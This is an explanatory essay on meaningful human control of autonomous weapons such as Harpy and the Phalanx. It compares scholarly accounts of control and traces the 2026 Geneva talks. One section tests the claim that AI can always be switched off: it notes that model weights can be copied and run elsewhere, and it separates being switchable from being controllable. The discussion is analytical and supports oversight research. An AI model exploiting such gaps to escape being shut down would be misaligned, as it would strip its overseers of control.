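# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and whether AI can be switched off

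## Autonomous weapons, the chain of action and two claims about control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets by itself. Engaging a target means applying force to it. United Nations texts use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The worry behind the talks is that people will lose control over the use of force. Most participants agree that people must keep some control, and many call it "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack for it to count as a human decision.

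*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. The weapon carries a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Its sensors measure heat, movement, sound or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit the profile. The person who activated it knows what kind of target it should hit, but not which specific one, or exactly where or when.

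The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require artificial intelligence, so even a landmine qualifies, though as an unsophisticated one. The US military's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued that any definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because the concern is about future ones. Whether autonomous weapons already exist therefore depends largely on the definition used.

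### Three weapons

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that has defended US warships against incoming missiles and aircraft since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about twenty seconds. Sailors supervise guns of this kind and can cancel or suspend an attack. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to. Guns like the Phalanx are fairly uncontroversial because they stay on their ships, perform a few fixed tasks and mostly aim at objects that no civilian would be flying.

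Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that flies over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. It attacks the radars of air defence systems. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises it as "Fully Autonomous" and says that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. A homing missile can attack the same radars, but Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that a person directs the missile, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target. The newer Harpy NG can patrol a preset area for several hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, point out that during that time civilians may enter the area, or the enemy may do something unexpected, so that the conditions that justified the launch no longer hold.

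The person does much more with the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. In earlier versions, an operator flew the drone, chose the target, and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, the drone could still pursue the operator's target. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because "locking on" to a target that a person has picked is different from picking one. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

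That border is sometimes unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, so software at least partly determined the choice within each group. The drones could also correct their course after losing the signal.

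### The chain of action

Each of these weapons fires at the end of a long series of human and machine steps called the chain of action. The chain begins with **design and testing**, when engineers choose the sensors, the target profile and any built-in limits. The governing U.S. text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires developers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. Lawyers review it, and three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, with a second round of approval before troops receive them. Supervised guns that protect crewed ships from missiles are exempt from that senior review. In 2026 the White House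 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

The next step is **the commander's objective**. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) used NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to reconstruct how NATO gets from this objective to a strike. NATO's governing council decides to intervene and gives the commander political aims, restrictions and broad sets of permitted targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander turns these into military tasks.

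**The choice of target** follows, and it can take months. Staff study how the enemy's systems fit together, check the intelligence, assess each possible target against the law and the rules of engagement, and rank those that remain. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each one. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work, most of it long before a weapon is used. For an autonomous weapon, the choice may specify only a type of target, such as "radars of this model", rather than a particular radar.

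Planners then **choose the weapon**. They match it to the target and estimate the harm to civilians and their property before the commander assigns the mission to a unit.

**Activation** is when the munition is launched or a crew switches a gun to automatic mode. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because people must make the legal judgement and this is their last chance to do so before the weapon selects a target itself.

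**Search** and **engagement** come next. NATO forces divide the execution of a strike into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means getting a positive identification, and "target" covers the last checks on law, policy and risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) calls the sequence that ends in an attack a "kill chain". Militaries automated its parts one at a time before they built weapons that combined them all.

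In the last step, **assessment**, staff work out what the strike did and whether it was lawful, and feed the findings back into the commander's objectives. They may need people on the ground, because harm to civilians is often hard to see from the air.

In ordinary air war, the pilot does not watch over all this. In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof describes an imaginary but routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Staff on the ground have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer indicates the best moment, and the pilot presses the release without seeing the compound. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Many people control such a strike at different stages, and Ekelhof thinks the debate goes wrong when it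 considers only the person who pulls the trigger.

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies whichever weapon the commander chooses. Three of its principles matter most:

- Distinction: the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
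- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if its expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to avoid harming civilians, or at least to keep the harm to a minimum.

People using an ordinary bomb can apply these rules to one known target, but the ICRC argues that people using an autonomous weapon have to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area it covers and for as long as it is active. How hard that is depends on the target. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon built to recognise the sonar signature of a particular submarine, but a lorry that soldiers have taken over may look just like the one behind it, which is full of fleeing civilians.

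### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists usually describe the human role with three phrases, which Scharre and Horowitz define. A person is "in the loop" if the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. A person is "on the loop" if the machine can perform the whole function alone while someone monitors it and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop".

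The word "function" is the problem. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a toaster and a mine both work by a simple mechanical switch and both leave people out of the loop once someone has set them. The mine is dangerous only because of the task it performs.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, uses adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to obstacles ahead, to show that a person's place in or on the loop depends on how the loop is defined. If the loop is the driving of the car, the driver is in it, steering and turning the system on and off. If it is only the management of speed and distance, the driver is on it, watching. DiNapoli finds the same problem with the drones the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. The pilot is supposed to "call plays", like a coach, and the drones carry them out. DiNapoli finds it tempting to describe this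 pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

Whether a human is in the loop with Harpy depends on how much of the mission the loop covers. People chose the area and the kind of target and launched the munition, so they are in a loop that covers the whole mission, but nobody is in one that covers only the choice of which radar to attack. *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), an essay in the magazine Providence, makes the same point about a pilot who releases a weapon. It also objects that the loop metaphor leads people to start from the machine's task and then look for somewhere to put the human.

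The same weapon can be classed as having an operator "in the loop" or "on the loop", depending on policy. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which would put the operator "in the loop".

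Even the people who write and apply the rules on human control misunderstand each other. DiNapoli quotes a US colonel responsible for defences against small drones, who told reporters in 2021 that his office had no authority "to have a human out of the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies to such statements that US policy contains no human-in-the-loop requirement. The two statements are compatible because the colonel was talking about rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the general directive. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

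A scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which Amoroso and Tamburrini present in slightly modified form, avoids the problem by naming the steps. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses. At the third, the program selects the target, but a person must approve. At the fourth, the program selects and engages the target while a person can abort, as with a supervised Phalanx. At the fifth, which includes Harpy, people set the goals before launch and take no further part.

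### The two claims

The first claim is that humans remain the decisive element in an autonomous weapon's chain of action, even if no one picks the individual target. The argument is that people design the weapon, authorise its use and start it, and the machine only carries out what they have set in motion.

Agreement that a human starts the attack evidently leaves most of the policy question open. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that states may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and if humans still decide when and how to employ the weapon. The ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, but it argues that this person must be able to foresee the possible strikes. It therefore concludes that states should ban weapons with unpredictable effects, as well as those that target people.

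The second claim is that AI systems in general are controllable because they can always be switched off. The argument is that they need electricity, chips and buildings, and people can take any of these away.

Judging that claim requires a rough idea of how a large AI model runs. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually several for a large model, in a data centre that provides power, cooling and network connections. Software cuts a user's request into short pieces of text called tokens and converts them into numbers. The chips combine these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, which yields a probability for each possible next token.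 The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A company with many users runs many copies of the same model at once, often in several data centres. Cutting the power to one building stops only the copies in that building, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can start another.

A system is *switchable* when some person or body has the means to stop every running copy of it. It is *controllable* when people can stop or redirect it in time and with consequences they would accept. Those who make the second claim infer from AI's physical dependence that it is switchable, then treat switchable as if it meant controllable. A sailor supervising a Phalanx can stop it. Whether that amounts to control depends on whether the sailor can recognise a wrong target within the few seconds the gun needs to destroy it, and whether the ship can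 accept the risk of holding fire when the object on the radar may be a missile.

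## What meaningful human control means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The month before, Lord Astor, a junior defence minister, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. In a 2011 note, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system assessed the principles of the law properly. The promise of human control committed the government to little if it could also hold this position.

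Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has come up as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that setting some parameters in advance is not enough, because humans would do that for any autonomous weapon anyone has in mind. In a Commons debate in June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister still assured MPs that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive weapon runs in automatic mode.

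### Why "individual attacks"

The phrase spread quickly, usually without the words "over individual attacks". Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that speakers could now mean control over the weapon, over its selection of targets or over each attack. Someone can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a commander may be able to launch and recall a weapon at will but know almost nothing about what it is about to hit.

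Article 36 explained its choice of words in a background paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016. The law of armed conflict is addressed to people, so a machine cannot apply or obey it. A weapon that strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles only carries out a process, and the commander must judge beforehand whether the result will be lawful. The law requires this judgement for each attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the objective, choose the means, and cancel or suspend it in certain circumstances.

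An attack may include several strikes on several objects, and Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would broaden what counts as a single attack. In its example, if a group of fighting vehicles are all in an area that the commander knows, one judgement can reasonably cover strikes on each of them. The further the vehicles scatter, the less the commander knows about the surroundings of each one, and the law does not specify at what point the judgement becomes worthless. From this, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, drew the practical rule that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next until a person orders it to. An order from someone planning the whole campaign does not count, because that person is too far removed from the particular attack.

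The 2016 background paper also replaced the earlier requirements with four key elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology: the weapon responds in expected ways, avoids serious harm when it fails, and makes sense to the people who use it.
- Accurate information for the user: what the attack should achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in.
- Human judgement and action at the right time, with some chance to intervene later: a person activates the weapon while the information is still fresh, and may need a way to stop it if it operates for a long time.
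- Accountability to a certain standard, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

The demand on the technology and the possibility of intervening after launch are both new. Article 36 also says that, in any given environment, a larger search area and a longer search reduce control by making the outcome harder to predict. The outcome may still be easier to predict over a wide stretch of sea than in a few streets.

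Roff and Moyes use the same four elements but are less strict about intervention. They would let another system or process intervene instead of a person, and they allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. A built-in timer might therefore meet their requirement.

### What the operator has to know

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the weapons that armed forces already use. In one of their cases, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no meaningful control. Article 36 uses a similar case.

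A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines this information with knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether the particular shot is lawful.

From such cases they derive three components:

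- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the operators have had proper training, so that they can control it effectively.

Unlike Article 36's lists, Horowitz and Scharre's includes training. It leaves out accountability as a separate element because they expect that a person who makes an informed decision will also be answerable for it.

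Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave intervention after launch out of their account of meaningful human control. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group to which Article 36's staff belonged, had proposed that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock, and that soldiers have fired into areas they could not fully observe since at least the catapult. If this kind of control has hardly ever existed in war, its absence cannot be what is new about autonomous weapons. They prefer Article 36's more modest requirement of "adequate" information. They also leave open whether control has to cover each attack or whether a decision at some higher level might be enough.

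People disagree more deeply about what the requirement is for. Some see it as a way to make sure that weapons comply with existing law, in which case a weapon that people can use lawfully needs nothing more. Others, whom Horowitz and Scharre call maximalists, want a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality, and think a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre find three objections to such a weapon in the literature: nobody might be to blame when it malfunctioned, some judgements are moral ones that people ought to make themselves, and a faulty weapon could attack a great many wrong targets.

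### Reasons and responsibility

The worry about blame led two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, to the literature on free will. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) adapts a theory by Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help someone in the street fails the first requirement, because they see the reason to go but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second, because the reasons are somebody else's. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turns the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing. A system must meet both to be under meaningful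 human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

Suppose a viewer sees Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Because it was raining, the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost this year.

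The corresponding test for a weapon is whether it would detect children at the target if there were any, detect none if there were none, and act accordingly. Its behaviour would also have to change if the facts or the relevant people's reasons changed in a way that mattered morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the weapon meet a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

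Good results are not enough to show tracking. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it had learned to do so by relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

**Tracing** requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

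A weapon can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, an officer who wants to spare civilians might know that a weapon cannot recognise them and accept the blame in advance, but still send it into a town in the hope that the streets are empty. The weapon would meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition, because it would strike just the same if the streets were full.

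A weapon that responds to the right reasons can still fail the tracing condition. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of failed tracing, the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for its use, but they have had too little training and overestimate what it can do. Even if such a weapon behaved well for years, nobody would both understand it and feel answerable for it.

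They agree with Roorda that a commander can be in control from far away and long before the strike, but they doubt that following NATO's procedures guarantees it. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, has listed what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. A procedure can require a general to assess all this even if the general is unable to.

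Oddly, the theory implies that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however bad, and it is clear whom to prosecute. Control in this sense is necessary for acceptable use but does not make the use lawful. The theory also does not settle whose reasons the weapon should respond to, for example the officer's, the designer's or the legislature's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who share their definition may therefore disagree about a given weapon.

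### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini define control by the roles that law and ethics give to humans. One role is the "fail-safe actor", who keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. They think people would be needed for this even if machines made fewer mistakes overall, because machines make different mistakes than people do. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken turtles for rifles and school buses for ostriches, errors that a human operator would easily catch.

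The human must also be an "accountability attractor", someone a court can hold responsible. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so a commander whose weapon did something bizarre can plead that it was unforeseeable. The manufacturer, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon can plead the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that making the state pay compensation would not solve this, because compensation repairs damage but does not condemn the act as a criminal conviction does.

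The last role, "moral agency enactor", rests on human dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, there is in a sense no one who decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is disrespectful even to an enemy. Susanne Burri answers that a robot following its program shows no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that Burri reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate and leaves out the value of the life. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges such human-centred arguments more generally, including the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer and risk sacrifice. Of the three roles, moral agency is the weakest basis for a rule because it depends on a moral view that many people reject. Burri's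 argument does not address the other two roles, which are to prevent malfunctions and to show who should answer for them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula because the amount of control the roles require depends on the weapon and how it is used. Requiring control only at the planning stage, which the Dutch government considers sufficient, would leave a weapon unrestrained after launch even where civilians are present. A ban on all autonomy would prohibit even uncontroversial defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

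They propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, for example whether it attacks or defends, whether it aims at people, whether civilians are present, and whether it loiters, learns or flies in a swarm. The "then" part prescribes a level of control from Sharkey's scale.

By default, a person must choose each target, with or without suggestions from a program. States could agree on exceptions. For a purely defensive weapon that fires only at objects, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. A program could select targets for a person to approve if planners had chosen those targets in advance, or if the weapon operated on the high seas or in a desert with no civilians. A weapon may not select and attack targets without further human involvement unless the area and time are so limited that the operator is really making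 the choice. Missiles that divide up a line of tanks among themselves would be allowed, because the operator has already chosen the line.

### A radar hunter over a port

The accounts give different results for a weapon like Harpy. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes the weapon as "fire and forget", with a seeker that covers a wide range of radio frequencies. According to Brookings, the older Harpy can search for two and a half hours.

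Suppose an officer launches a munition of this kind against mobile air-defence radars that intelligence has reported around an enemy port. The officer has set the search area and the type of radar to attack, and cannot call the munition back. The docks are working and the ferries are running. An hour after launch, a radar crew drives from an empty quay to the ferry terminal's car park and switches the radar on. The munition picks up the signal and dives at the radar.

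The radar is a military objective in either place. The difficulty is proportionality, since the strike may now kill a crowd of passengers.

Under Article 36's 2013 list, the officer performed a positive action and can be held accountable, but may have lacked adequate information about the target area. The 2016 elements count more clearly against the officer, because the search was long, the port was busy and nobody could intervene. But Article 36 says only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary", so its absence does not definitely rule out meaningful control. Roff and Moyes's rule against moving from one attack to the next has no effect on a single munition, which can strike only once. If the officer had sent a dozen to hit radars all over the port over an afternoon, the rule would apply only if the strikes counted as separate attacks rather than one.

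Horowitz and Scharre would accept that the officer couldn't call the munition back, as long as the officer knew enough at launch to judge the attack lawful. The officer knew enough if there was good intelligence that the crews never left the naval side of the harbour, but not if the crews regularly drove around the town.

Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, tracing holds if the officer understood that the seeker detects radars and not people, and accepted responsibility for the result. Assuming the officer wanted to spare the passengers, tracking fails because the munition would have dived whether or not they were there. Like the classifier that looked for snow, it relies on a signal that often goes with the right answer. The same munition could meet the tracking condition over an empty coast, where there would be no passengers to spare. It would also meet the condition over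 the port if the officer didn't care about the passengers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow this use of the munition, because it attacks, loiters, operates among civilians and chooses its own target. The radar's move to the ferry terminal is the kind of surprise they warn about.

Some of these results would change with a different design. IAI also sells a Mini Harpy with a camera and a "man in the loop" mode, and Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as saying that the operator can stop an attack at any stage. The last column of the table shows the results if the officer had used a munition like this, with an operator watching the video.

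| Account | What decides the case | Control without a link? | Control with video and a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Information about the target area | Doubtful | Probably |
| Article 36, 2016, and Roff and Moyes | Length of search, complexity of the port, chance to intervene | Probably not | Probably |
| Horowitz and Scharre | What the officer knew at launch | Yes, if intelligence covered the radars' movements | Yes |
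| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Whether the passengers' presence would change the outcome, and whether someone understands the weapon and their own responsibility | No, if the officer wanted to spare them | Yes, if the operator has time to see them and react |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Offensive use, loitering, civilians nearby | No | No, unless the operator also chooses the target |

Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter than the rest in the last column. They accept a veto as sufficient human control only for defensive weapons that fire at objects, because they think people trust a machine too readily when their only task is to overrule it.

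### Too vague, or too strict?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the argument to what "meaningful" means. The port case partly supports their warning, since people who all support meaningful human control could disagree about whether the officer had it.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, also finds no agreed threshold and examines each of the 2013 elements. Trabucco argues that the law already obliges commanders to gather information. Accountability comes after the attack and has no effect on how the weapon behaves. Requiring a person to authorise each engagement would remove the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. Like Ekelhof, Trabucco would rather look for control across the weapon's whole life, including its design and the planning of operations.

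Some of these criticisms are mistaken. Article 36 asked for a positive action to start an attack, and an attack can include several engagements, so its rule doesn't require a button press for each. Roff and Moyes also answer the criticism about accountability by arguing that people who expect to face consequences behave differently beforehand. Trabucco is right that the demand for information adds little to existing law, except where a new weapon makes commanders more likely to treat a whole afternoon of finding and striking targets as one attack.

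The complaint that the standard is too strict is harder to answer. The HARM is a homing missile that pilots fire at radars, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* points out that nobody supervises such a missile after launch, even though the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital. A HARM would also hit the car park at the ferry terminal, so if the officer at the port lacked control, perhaps the pilot does too.

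The difference is one of degree. The pilot believes there is a radar to shoot at now and has to rely on that belief for a few minutes. Harpy searches for more than thirty times as long. That seems enough to treat the two weapons differently, but none of these accounts includes a maximum search time.

Armed forces have set such a limit themselves. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the British missile Brimstone could originally find targets only by searching for them itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. A strict rule would also have ruled out few existing weapons. Scharre noted in CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) that Harpy was then the only weapon in use that loitered over a wide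 area, searching for targets and attacking them by itself, although the technology was decades old.

To the objection that "meaningful" is vague, Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states defined them. The alternatives support this. UN texts speak of "control and human judgement", and Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, describes the American directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as "ambiguous and possibly elastic".

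The law of armed conflict already uses open standards. Nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes "excessive" in relation to a military advantage, and lawyers disagree about what counts as harm or advantage. Commanders have to apply the rule anyway, and its meaning develops as people argue about commanders' decisions. The meaning of "meaningful" could develop in the same way.

But that requires decided cases, and it is unclear what counts as an "attack" in the cases that most need judging. Roff and Moyes concede that flexible law can change through abuse as well as through need. More detailed schemes would leave less room for such abuse. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, the choice of weapon for the target, control over the context, predictability and accountability. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, states would negotiate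 exceptions for particular weapons and uses, and a person would have to choose the target in any use they had not agreed on, such as the hunt over the port.

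## What governments have agreed about human control

In September 2026, after more than ten years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a text about human control of autonomous weapons. It is not a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted it.

The text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without settling what kind of instrument it would be. The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. During its second session in 2024, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a running draft, which guided the work from then on.

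### Three versions of the text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows where the talks stood on 18 December 2025. This provisional draft prohibited the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. For other autonomous weapons it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures including these five:

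- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations get due regard.
- Effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- No significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, for instance through machine learning during the mission, unless a human intervenes.
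- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself.
- A defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each target. A munition like Harpy could satisfy the list if the crew limited its search to a short time and an area they knew well, and if it destroyed itself when the time ran out.

A draft of the final report went out on 7 July, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, and also welcomed a new requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it regretted that the draft no longer included the restriction on targets. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against "military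 objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are military objectives only for a time, so a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes.

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had proposed during the final day to "stop the clock".

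| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, which need not be constant and direct | "Control and human judgement" |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Included, but some states objected to "shall" | Removed |

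Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the final report "significantly watered down" and says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on the changes. By its account, the report no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and it omits the four requirements on matters such as predictability. The report still includes the description of the weapons, the requirement of control and judgement, and the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

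The chair, In den Bosch, explained on 3 September that the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was dropped because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, meeting transcript). Leaving the matter to a future negotiation avoided both problems, but it also left arms manufacturers mostly out of the text. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities.

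The group has repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and national policies on military AI largely avoid the term. Some delegations objected that the concept is absent from the law of armed conflict and has no agreed meaning. Mexico, in a United Nations transcript, called such requirements a foundation for meaningful human control. The final report keeps a weaker requirement, that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A weapon that a commander understands this well is probably fairly predictable anyway, but manufacturers no longer have a property to test for.

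The change in the applicable law is smaller than it looks. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Human Rights Watch says the final version covers only IHL, while In den Bosch described it as covering international law "applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed a similar phrase, which Norway understood to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. The difference would matter more outside war, for example if police forces acquired such weapons.

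### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft already omitted the word "meaningful". During the last week of talks, a side event in Geneva was subtitled "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Delegates spent much of that week discussing the order of the other words, because "human" modifies both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only "judgement" in "control and human judgement".

Israel wanted the change. Its delegate argues in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of a debate that week, that the old phrase encourages people to think of continuous supervision. Humans can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission and activate the weapon. The United Kingdom agreed with the new order because it saw human controls as only one part of what keeps a weapon lawful, and thought states also need controls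 on the machine itself.

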